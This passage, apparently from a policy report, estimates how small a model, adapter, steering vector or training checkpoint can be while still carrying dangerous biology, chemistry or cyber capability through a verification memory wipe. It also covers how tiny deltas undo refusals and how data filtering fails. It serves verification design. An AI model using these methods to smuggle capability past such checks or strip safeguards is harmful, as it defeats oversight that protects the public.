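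ln(highest density) = A × t + B

where A and B are constants that the researchers fitted to 29 open models. According to Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, the fit gives a doubling about every 3.3 months. Density would then grow by a factor of 2^(12/3.3), or about 12, in a year. If a score needs 8 billion parameters today, the law predicts that about 650 million will be enough a year from now.

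The DeepSeek students improved even faster, with a fourfold reduction in size in four months, or a halving every two months, but that rate comes from a single pair of models. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability, so density is relative and depends on the chosen benchmarks. Developers also optimise for those benchmarks, so the measured rate is probably too high for abilities that the benchmarks miss.

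Better data, algorithms and model designs all raise density. For example, developers now train small models on far more text. Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022. The extra training may offset some of the reduction in bytes, because heavily trained models lose more ability when developers round their weights. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2026 may need more bits per weight than one from 2024 to keep its ability, so the smallest usable file for a given capability may shrink more slowly than the number of parameters it requires.

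### Facts do not get smaller

The densing law fails for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* asked models 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure, whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models scored about the same as older ones of the same size. If the law held for facts as it does for reasoning, scores would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

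The paper explains this by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts and those that hold skills, such as reasoning or following instructions. A better training method can teach a skill with fewer parameters, but a fact such as a founding date takes the same number of bits regardless of the training method. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters also predicted factual knowledge better than the number active per token, so removing experts probably removes facts.

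The three small models of 2026 show a similar split. On MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools, Muse Glimmer scored 75.5%, Qwen3.6-27B 62.5% and Gemma 4 31B 54.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, all three scored between 22.0% and 23.6%. Models of nearly the same size can differ greatly in skill, depending on their training, but seem to have similar amounts of knowledge. Three models are too few to settle this, and Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning as well as knowledge.

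The amount of knowledge a dangerous capability needs therefore matters a lot to a verifier. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that about 30 MB is enough to hold the personal details of a million people, so the facts of a narrow subject could fit in a small part of a gibibyte. A model that specializes in one subject may not need the many gigabytes that a model with general knowledge does.

### Biology and chemistry scores

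Evaluations of dangerous capabilities usually test the strongest models available and rarely compare the same kind of model at different sizes. Reflection AI's safety tests are useful here because they cover 13 open models, from Muse Glimmer to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Four of the tests come from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and use expert-level questions. For each of these, Reflection AI gives a reference score from human experts, who in most cases answered questions in their own field.

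| Test | Beam | Highest of the 13 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 52% | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |

The lowest of the 13 scores on each test, 43.2% on molecular biology and 48.3% on human pathogens, was above the human reference. So Muse Glimmer, whose text-handling part would take 14 GB at 4 bits, also beat the reference on both. It may know more than its scores suggest, because any refusals on these tests counted as wrong answers, and it refused 77% of the high-risk requests in a separate test, more than any other model.

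Size made little difference on the human pathogen test, where Beam narrowly came first and Kimi K3, with more than five times as many parameters, scored 60%. Size seems to matter more on World-Class Biology, which requires rarer expertise and where Kimi K3 led Beam by 10 points. This would make sense if rare knowledge is harder to fit in a small model than common specialist knowledge.

Older results are less detailed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned its 120-billion-parameter open model to be dangerous, as an attacker might. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned model without any such training. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter coding model scored at or below gpt-oss-120b and two other open models on biology and chemistry. On the chemistry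 part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, the models that Reflection AI tested scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

High scores on these tests are weak evidence of practical danger. Reflection AI also asked 20 people without scientific training to spend five hours planning a hypothetical laboratory project with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. The trial was too small to show any effect of model size, but it suggests that a model can beat experts on a knowledge test and still be unable to guide a beginner through a long project. An experienced user might get more out of the same model.

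In the model card *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate at most. None of these evaluations includes an 8-billion-parameter model, so the 4 GB file from the start of the section has no comparable biology score.

### Cyber-security scores

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which scored two leading open models on 70 narrow tasks and on simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the long simulations it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap between the two kinds of test was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which equalled Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but scored below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the main simulation.

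AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and because a model may stall either from lacking a particular cyber skill or from losing track of a long plan. Either cause would also affect a small model that a prover had trained for one narrow skill.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber when it came out, but significantly less capable than the best closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's result, because a lag of a few months could correspond to a large difference in skill. In April 2026, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. In October, Epoch AI put the lag on cyber at six to seven months, compared with an average of four months on its general capability index in May.

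In Reflection AI's cyber tests, success declined quickly as the challenges got harder. Its models attempted 50 challenges from the security company Irregular. The two best solved 31, and the weakest solved 6. Most models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges but only one to six of the 14 hard ones, and only one model solved the single expert challenge. The models failed to solve most of the ten challenges that required long sequences of work.

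These results are all for large or medium-sized models, since AISI and CAISI tested only leading models. Reflection AI says Beam is smaller than GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2 would take more than 250 GB at 4 bits per weight. The results suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model would come closest to a large model on short tasks with a checkable answer, but they don't show how well it would do.

A larger model may not be better at every security task. Tan and colleagues report that performance on a security benchmark peaked at a middle size, and they argue that large models tend to correct the small irregularities in their input that give an attack away. The finding changes little for a verifier worried about offensive use, because they tested only 12 models, which differed in much more than size, and the benchmark covers recognising attacks rather than carrying them out.

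### How fast a limit in gigabytes goes out of date

Suppose an agreement's negotiators find that the smallest known model with some dangerous capability takes 4 GB, and set their limit on residual memory safely below that. The figure of 4 GB records what developers had managed by a certain date. If the densing law holds for the capability, the smallest size after t months is

size(t) = size(0) × 2^(−t/3.3)

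The 4 GB would shrink to about 1.1 GB after six months and about 320 MB after a year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a slightly longer doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would leave about 370 MB after a year.

Muse Glimmer's text-handling part, at 14 GB, is about 13 times too large for a gibibyte. By the same formula, the size needed for its skills would halve every 3.3 months and fit in August 2027, about 12 months after Muse Glimmer's release. A prover willing to store the weights in fewer than 4 bits each could get there sooner. Epoch AI's measurement implies that a new frontier model's benchmark performance takes 6 to 12 months to fit on a consumer card, in about 16 GB. Shrinking that to a gibibyte would take about 13 months more, for a total of roughly 19 to 25 months.

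These projections shouldn't be extended much further. After two years, the formula would shrink 4 GB to 26 MB, which could hold about 50 million parameters at 4 bits. A model that small is very unlikely to have any capability that requires broad knowledge. *Densing Law of LLMs* predicts that the trend will last for a considerable period, but the evidence on factual knowledge suggests that a given capability has a minimum size. That minimum depends on how many facts the capability needs and how many of them the machines can obtain after the wipe.

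An agreement might also slow the trend by restricting the training runs that produce better small models, but it probably couldn't stop it. Developers learn much of what they know about small models from runs that need little hardware, and some of these would finish between two wipes. Compression methods would also continue to improve. The verifier would therefore have to date its estimate of the smallest dangerous model, and the parties would have to repeat the measurement every few months for as long as the limit depends on it.

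## How many bytes does a fine-tuning change take if the base model is reloaded?

A small stand-alone model has to contain grammar, general knowledge and the skill that the prover wants to keep. A delta on an approved model can leave out most of this because the reload supplies it. In the most common format, a delta can take up about 34 MB, less than a hundredth of the 4 GB that a small stand-alone model needs. The machines can add it to the reloaded weights almost at once. The small size and near-zero recovery compute make this the hardest case for a verifier.

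### How an adapter stores a change

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones beside them. A model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix W with d_in columns and d_out rows turns a list of d_in values into a list of d_out values. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling number, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The product BA is as large as W, but the file stores only B and A, so

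parameters per matrix = r × (d_in + d_out)

The number r is the rank. It limits how many independent patterns the change can combine.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, the adapter changes four matrices in each, and every matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 16, each matrix needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters. The 128 matrices need 16.8 million, and at 16 bits each they take

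16.8 × 10⁶ × 16 ÷ 8 = 33.6 × 10⁶ bytes, or 33.6 MB

The original 128 matrices contain 2.1 billion weights and take up 4.3 GB, so the adapter is 128 times smaller. A gibibyte can hold 32 adapters of this size.

The adapter file grows in proportion to the rank. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines counts 3 million adapter parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, with every layer adapted. At 16 bits per parameter, these take up 6 MB and 1.4 GB. A prover with a gibibyte could therefore store an adapter of rank up to about 195 for this model.

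To find out what rank is enough, the company trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on two public collections of example answers and compared them with full fine-tuning, which may change every weight. The high-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. The low-rank ones kept pace at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, probably because they ran out of capacity.

If an adapter stores 2 bits per parameter and each training token supplies about 1 bit, as in the earlier figures, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can absorb all the information in roughly 6 million tokens, and an adapter that fills a gibibyte can absorb the information in about a billion. Most fine-tuning sets have fewer than a billion tokens, while pretraining sets have about ten thousand times that many. So a one-gibibyte limit probably stops a prover only from saving the full effect of a long further pretraining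 run as an adapter.

Reinforcement learning needs even fewer bytes. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B matched full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. On a larger set, adapters of several ranks improved another 8-billion-parameter model almost exactly as fast as full fine-tuning did. The company predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but it did not test this.

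### From megabytes to bytes

An even simpler change adds a fixed list of numbers, called a bias vector or steering vector, to the output of each layer, whatever the input. Llama-3.1-8B passes 4,096 values between its 32 layers, so one vector per layer takes 131,072 numbers, or 262 KB at 16 bits. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained such vectors by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The instruction-trained version of the model improved from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as full fine-tuning.

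Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, did the same for Qwen2.5-7B with vectors totaling 100,352 numbers, or 201 KB. The vectors raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 45.9% to 76.7%. The researchers had trained the vectors on those same problems, although without the correct answers. On 4,500 other problems, the vectors raised the score from 46.3% to 70.9%, which is a fairer measure of their effect.

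The smallest adapters come from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Its method, TinyLoRA, finds the main patterns in each frozen weight matrix and combines them using fixed random numbers. Training sets only a few multipliers, which all the matrices can share. The file needs to contain only these multipliers, because a machine can recompute everything else from the base model and a random seed.

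| Base model | What the prover would store | Size at 16 bits | Test | Untrained | With the change | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rank-64 adapter | 40 MB | MATH-500 | 45.9% | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rank-16 adapter | 10 MB | MATH-500 | 45.9% | 73.9% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One vector per layer | 262 KB | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One vector per layer | 201 KB | MATH-500 | 45.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
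| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 numbers | 392 bytes | Average of six maths tests | 40.3% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 numbers | 26 bytes | Average of six maths tests | 40.3% | 50.1% | 55.2% |

The MATH-500 rows come from Vakada and colleagues, and the last two rows come from the TinyLoRA experiments. By these figures, 392 bytes preserved 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 26 bytes preserved 66%.

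The TinyLoRA paper's best-known result is that training 13 numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The starting score is doubtful, because another table in the paper cites earlier work that gives the model 88.2% before fine-tuning. From that baseline, the gain is less than 4 points. The average over six tests is better evidence, because most of those tests are harder and leave more room for improvement.

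The size of the change depends more on the base model than on the task. With 16 numbers, the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model got 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while the 7-billion-parameter version got 66% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues expect models with trillions of parameters to need only a handful of numbers for many tasks. Model size isn't the only factor, though, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is as large as the model in the table but got only 29% of its gain from 196 numbers, and Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models.

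Storing these tiny adapters at lower precision doesn't help. In experiments with adapters under 1 KB, those stored as 32-bit numbers scored better than 16-bit ones of the same total size. A verifier gains little from this, since the files are already far below any limit a wipe could enforce.

Switching to a slightly different version of the approved model may make an old delta useless, but a verifier can't rely on this. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors between related models. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-trained version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. However, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did without any.

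### Exact deltas and sparse changes

A prover that has fine-tuned all of a model's weights, instead of an adapter, could store a list of the weights that changed and their new values. The size of this list depends on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged, so the list would save almost no space.

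R1-Zero is the largest case. Its training ran for more than 8,000 steps, yet 86% of its weights stayed the same as in the base model. The formula for sparse files applies here, with z as the unchanged fraction:

bits per weight = H(0.86) + 0.14 × 16 ≈ 2.8

For a model with 671 billion weights, the fine-tuning change takes about 240 GB, compared with 1.3 TB for the full model at 16 bits. Changes to the 7-billion-parameter models in the study would take about 0.8 to 5.2 GB. These figures are slightly too low for an exact copy, because the researchers counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

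Most of these lists would not fit in a gibibyte, but they record every change from training, which is much more than the ability requires. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.3 points higher on MATH-500 than 201 KB of vectors. An adapter also doesn't have to reproduce the full delta. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from reinforcement learning have almost the highest rank possible, so no low-rank adapter could match them exactly, yet low-rank adapters reach similar scores.

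Work on distributed reinforcement learning uses far smaller files to repeatedly send new weights from the machines that train a model to the machines that run it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of 16-bit weights stay the same from one training step to the next because of rounding. A 16-bit weight cannot change by less than about 1/256 of its own size, which is about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. The training machines also keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which a typical step in these runs changes a weight by about 0.000003. These small changes add up, and this 16-bit weight changes only after about 13 steps in the same direction.

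Miahi and Belilovsky cut each update of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 140 MB without loss by sending only the changed weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that a similar method makes updates 60 to 101 times smaller for models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. These figures are for single updates. A complete delta is larger because many more weights cross the rounding threshold over hundreds or thousands of steps.

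### Bringing out an ability the model already has

Twenty-six bytes cannot contain much mathematics. The tiny adapters more plausibly work because the base model could already solve many of the problems and training made it do so more reliably. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style of answering had to change, for example to writing out longer working.

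Sinii and Balagansky's team trained a single vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector takes about 7 KB, and it closed more than half the gap between the untrained model and one with a trained vector in every layer. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". When the researchers removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each question instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Adding that word doesn't teach the model any mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

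Vakada and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning, answer each MATH-500 problem several times and took its most common answer. This scored 73.4%, against 45.9% for a single answer, so repeated attempts alone gave 88% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The training then taught the model to give its most common answer on the first attempt.

Some of the largest gains probably reflect a change in answer format. In the experiments by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K before training and 70.4% after training with one vector per layer. The scoring accepted answers only in a prescribed format, which a model without instruction training is unlikely to use. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its reinforcement learning tests because Qwen's developers had pretrained their models on data that improves mathematics. That pretraining may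 be one reason Qwen models respond to such small changes.

The size of the update needed also depends on the kind of training. With 13 parameters, TinyLoRA scored 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning but 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the example answers, which the model has to absorb in supervised fine-tuning but not in reinforcement learning.

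Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics, where a program can check the answers and base models were trained on enormous amounts of practice material. Vakada and colleagues also improved scores on questions about diagrams and audio, but mostly by only a few points. None of these studies measured a dangerous ability. Still, a verifier has no reason to expect a useful minimum size for a change that only brings out abilities the approved model already has.

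A very small change can also undo a model's trained-in refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that no model's safeguards are permanent, so the parties must judge an approved model as if it had no safeguards.

### Storing what the model does not know

The results differ for new knowledge. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) trained the same rank-4 adapter for a small model with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. The training data included invented facts that the model could not work out, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while reinforcement learning stored none.

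Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that a model produces. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed it in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, and it never guessed an eight-digit one. This limits what the 26-byte results can mean for a verifier, because a prover cannot use reinforcement learning to give a model arbitrary facts, however many attempts the model makes.

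Supervised fine-tuning can add facts, but they take up space. Tan and colleagues measured how much adapters can store by training them on random strings, as *How much do language models memorize?* did with whole models. Their adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. At those rates, the 33.6 MB adapter from the worked example could hold about 4 to 7 MB of random data. The researchers treat their figures as minimums because the stored amount was still rising when training ended. They didn't test any model above 1.5 billion parameters.

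Adapters on the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention parts, which combine information from different tokens. A byte count therefore gives a verifier only a rough idea of what an adapter contains. Once the researchers let training adjust one extra scaling number, an adapter on an untrained network of random weights stored slightly more than one on a pretrained model. With a better base model, it takes far fewer bytes to bring out an ability, but an adapter can't store more random facts.

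Ordinary facts are harder to train into a model than these capacities suggest. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) reports training rank-1 adapters on the answers to questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not answer. The adapters changed only the model's feed-forward layers and had about 1.8 million parameters, or 3.5 MB. Adapters trained on 500 new facts learned almost all of them, and those trained on 3,000 learned 98%. But the model forgot some things it had known, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell as the number of new facts grew.

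Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested how much an adapter can store. They trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1,024 for two 8-billion-parameter models on lists of invented phone numbers and on deliberately false facts, using 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of data. At every rank, accuracy fell once the list became too long, and it fell sooner at lower ranks. One adapter could not hold a phone book of 64,000 tokens, but several smaller adapters with the same total number of parameters could, provided the right one was always selected.

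The form of the training data also mattered. When Back and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on recent scientific papers, turning each paper into 40 questions and answers nearly doubled an AI judge's rating of the model's answers, compared with training on the original text. The question-and-answer version was only about 50% longer. So when a small adapter fails to add knowledge, the cause may be poor training data rather than the adapter's size.

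### Knowledge as plain text

An adapter is an inefficient way to store facts. A question and answer of about 100 characters takes about 100 bytes, so 3,000 of them take about 300 KB as plain text, less than a tenth of the size of Pletenev and colleagues' adapter. The 64,000-token phone book takes less than 200 KB as plain text. A language model can also use text in its input without any training, so a verifier has to count text that survives the wipe as a possible carrier of knowledge.

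When Back and colleagues put the whole phone book into the models' input, accuracy dropped because the models had trouble using such a long text. The prover could use a search program to pick out the relevant passages, but it sometimes picks the wrong ones. Text works best for separate facts that a question clearly points to. It is less useful for questions that require understanding a subject, because the model must combine many facts in ways that no single passage explains.

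### Models that never read the hazardous text

An approved model could be one that never learned the dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of them, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but scored no better than chance on fill-in questions about knowledge related to biological weapons.

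The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on scientific text about the subject. After 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, this had largely failed in the filtered models. Safeguards added to models after training failed more than ten times sooner. The experiment therefore shows only that 305 million tokens was too little for these models and this training method, not how much text would be enough.

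This fine-tuning set is about 300 times larger than the million-token set in the earlier example, which only had to bring out an existing ability. But it is small compared with what the filter removed. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, roughly 150 times as many, although most of them were probably harmless. A model seems to need long exposure to a subject before it can use that knowledge, and a short period of fine-tuning afterwards does not replace that exposure.

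The result is less reassuring when converted to bytes. At two or three megabytes per million tokens, the whole fine-tuning set takes 0.6 to 0.9 GB uncompressed, which fits in a gibibyte. If a model can compress such text to about 1 bit per token, the set takes about 38 MB, though a model that has never studied the subject would probably need more. The fine-tuning also needed little computation, about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Neither the size of the text nor the time between daily wipes would have stopped the attempt, which failed because the training didn't work.

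The filtered models could still use text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, which takes one or two kilobytes. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

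The open-book test was easy, since each answer was in a short passage that a person could read too. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a model with a search tool adds little to what its user could do alone if the information is easy to find. The test does not show that a filtered model with a library of papers could guide somebody through a long laboratory project. Still, the result means that a verifier who relies on an approved model lacking dangerous knowledge also has to control which texts the machines can access after a wipe.

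Filtering is also unlikely to work equally well for every danger. Casper and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that it can give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. An attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that the details of the filter matter.

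Cyber-security is harder still, because finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list such abilities as an open problem for filtering. A model useful for defending software will probably already have much of the offensive knowledge, so a prover might need only a small delta to direct it toward attacks. For biology, an agreement might require an approved model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, and the prover would then have to carry far more through the wipe.

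## How much training state must survive for a training run to continue?

Developers regularly save the training state in a checkpoint, a set of files from which a run can resume after a machine fails. To continue exactly where it left off, a prover would have to carry the same state through every wipe. For a trillion-parameter model, that state takes about 10 TB, roughly 9,300 times the gibibyte that Amodo Design expects a wipe to miss. A prover willing to lose some time could drop 8 TB and keep only the weights, about 2 TB. But an unfinished model's weights take up as much space as a finished model's, and rebuilding them would take a lot of computation.

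### What a checkpoint holds

Each training step produces a gradient, the correction that the latest batch of data suggests for every weight. Gradients are noisy, so the optimizer smooths them before it moves anything. Adam, long the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

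w ← w − α × m ÷ (√v + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average gradient m gives the direction of each step, and the average squared gradient v scales it so that a weight with large, erratic gradients doesn't take larger steps than the others.

In 32-bit numbers, the two averages take 8 bytes per parameter, according to *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021). With weights at 16 bits, a trillion parameters need

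10¹² × (2 + 4 + 4) = 10¹³ bytes, or 10 TB

Some developers also keep 32-bit weights, which would bring the total to 12 TB. The rest of the state is tiny: the step count, the settings of the random-number generators and the position in the data. Gradients are large, but the machines compute new ones at every step, so the old ones don't have to survive. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates their size at about 1.34 TB per step for a 671-billion-parameter model.

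A co-author of *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* estimates that the training state of Kimi K3 is roughly 10 to 20 TB. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI trained it with a version of Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average per parameter. The weights would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits each and the averages 11.2 TB at 32 bits each, for a total of 16.8 TB. With Adam, which keeps two averages per parameter, the total would be 28 TB.

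The co-author uses the estimate to argue that a prover can't pass off a training step as an inference request. A request with a million tokens needs about 2 MB of input, while a training step needs the whole state, which is 5 to 10 million times as large. The co-author accepts that various tricks could shrink the state but points out how large the difference is. A prover facing a wipe would need to shrink the state less, because residual memory is much larger than a prompt.

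### What the averages remember

An average with decay rate β mostly reflects the last 1 ÷ (1 − β) steps. With the common settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m covers about ten steps and v about a thousand. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider ten seconds a reasonable order of magnitude for one step of a large run, which gives 8,640 steps a day and 518,400 in 60 days. At that rate, a thousand steps take almost three hours, so 8 of the 10 TB mostly reflect about the last three hours of training. The other 2 TB are the weights, which reflect the whole run.

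In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) randomly skipped updates to one of the two averages while training a 60-million-parameter model. Skipping updates to v gradually worsened the final result, while skipping updates to m destabilised training much more. Fortunately for a prover, m is also the average that training rebuilds in about ten steps.

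### Resuming with an empty optimizer state

A prover could therefore save only the weights, let the wipe erase both averages, and rebuild them from new gradients. Developers already do this for other reasons. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without Adam's averages as a common workflow. Its own restarts used a fresh optimizer and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 250 steps. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) grows a small model from three layers to six and then nine, and clears the optimizer state at each stage because the old averages come from a shallower network.

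The gradual start prevents a jump in the loss. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) analyses what happens when a weight's averages start from zero late in a run. The first gradient gives m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², so the weight moves by 0.1 ÷ √0.001, about 3.2 learning rates, whatever the size of the gradient. A weight with established averages and mostly noisy gradients moves only about 0.23 learning rates per step, because the noise in m largely cancels, so the restarted weight moves about 14 times as far. If the prover also resets the step count, Adam's built-in correction for starting at zero reduces the first move to one learning rate, and a low learning rate over the next few hundred steps limits the remaining damage.

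Topollai and Choromanska measured the lasting effect of resets on a 100-million-parameter model trained for 20,000 steps. When they emptied both averages every 1,000 steps, the final loss on unseen text was 3.161, compared with 3.155 without resets. Daily wipes would disrupt training less, because at ten seconds per step they would come 8,640 steps apart. But the model was ten thousand times smaller than the one a verifier would worry about. The researchers also regularly emptied the averages in a 350-million-parameter model, with the averages stored at 16 bits or fewer. Resets help there because rounding gradually freezes the averages, so those runs don't show how much harm a reset does on its own.

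A pessimistic estimate of the extra steps doesn't need the loss figures. If every restart wasted 250 steps, 60 daily wipes would waste 15,000, which is less than two days of training, or 3% of the run. If every restart wasted 1,000 steps, the full memory of v, the run would lose about a week, or 12%. The slowdown grows when fewer steps fit between wipes. At 40 seconds per step, a day has only 2,160 steps, and wasting 1,000 of them would slow the run by nearly half. A verifier could therefore make this shortcut slow the run more by wiping more often, but only if the prover can't save the averages in a smaller form.

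### Storing the averages in fewer bits

Rounding is risky for v because the update divides by its square root. Suppose m and √v are both 0.00001, so the weight moves by about one learning rate. If rounding turns v into zero, another gradient of the same size restores only a thousandth of v's original value. √v is then 32 times too small, so the weight moves 32 times too far.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Dense Adam States*, avoids this by spacing the possible values of v evenly on a logarithmic scale and reserving one code for exact zero. With both averages at 8 bits, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 72.90, slightly better than the 73.54 of an established 8-bit method. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. At very low precision, m becomes harder to store than v. *Pushing the Limits of Low-Bit Optimizers* (2025)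 attributes this to the sign, which takes part of each number's few bits and directly determines which way the weight moves.

At 8 bits, the two averages of a trillion-parameter model take 2 TB instead of 8. *Memory Efficient Optimizers with 4-bit States* (2023) halved that again, but training with so few bits is unstable, because the machines read, update and round the averages at every step. Each rounding error feeds into the next average:

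new error = β × old error + latest rounding error

If the rounding is off by b on average, the error in the stored value settles at b ÷ (1 − β), which is a thousand times b when β is 0.999. *BReD* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes this bias by adding a random offset before rounding and subtracting the same offset afterwards. The machine regenerates the offsets from a seed, so they don't need to be stored.

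Using this method, a 3.4-billion-parameter model trained with both averages at 4 bits. The optimizer state shrank from 25.53 GB to 3.58 GB, perplexity rose from 9.7 to 9.8, and training ran about 5% slower. Ordinary rounding to the same 4-bit values made Adam and three of the four other optimizers diverge on a 120-million-parameter model. At 3 bits, the smaller model trained with the method, but its perplexity was 19.0, compared with 18.3 at full precision. Training failed at 2 bits, though Zhan and colleagues don't regard this as a fundamental limit. They lacked the resources to test pretraining above 3.4 billion parameters. At the same compression ratio, 8 TB of averages would shrink to about 1.1 TB.

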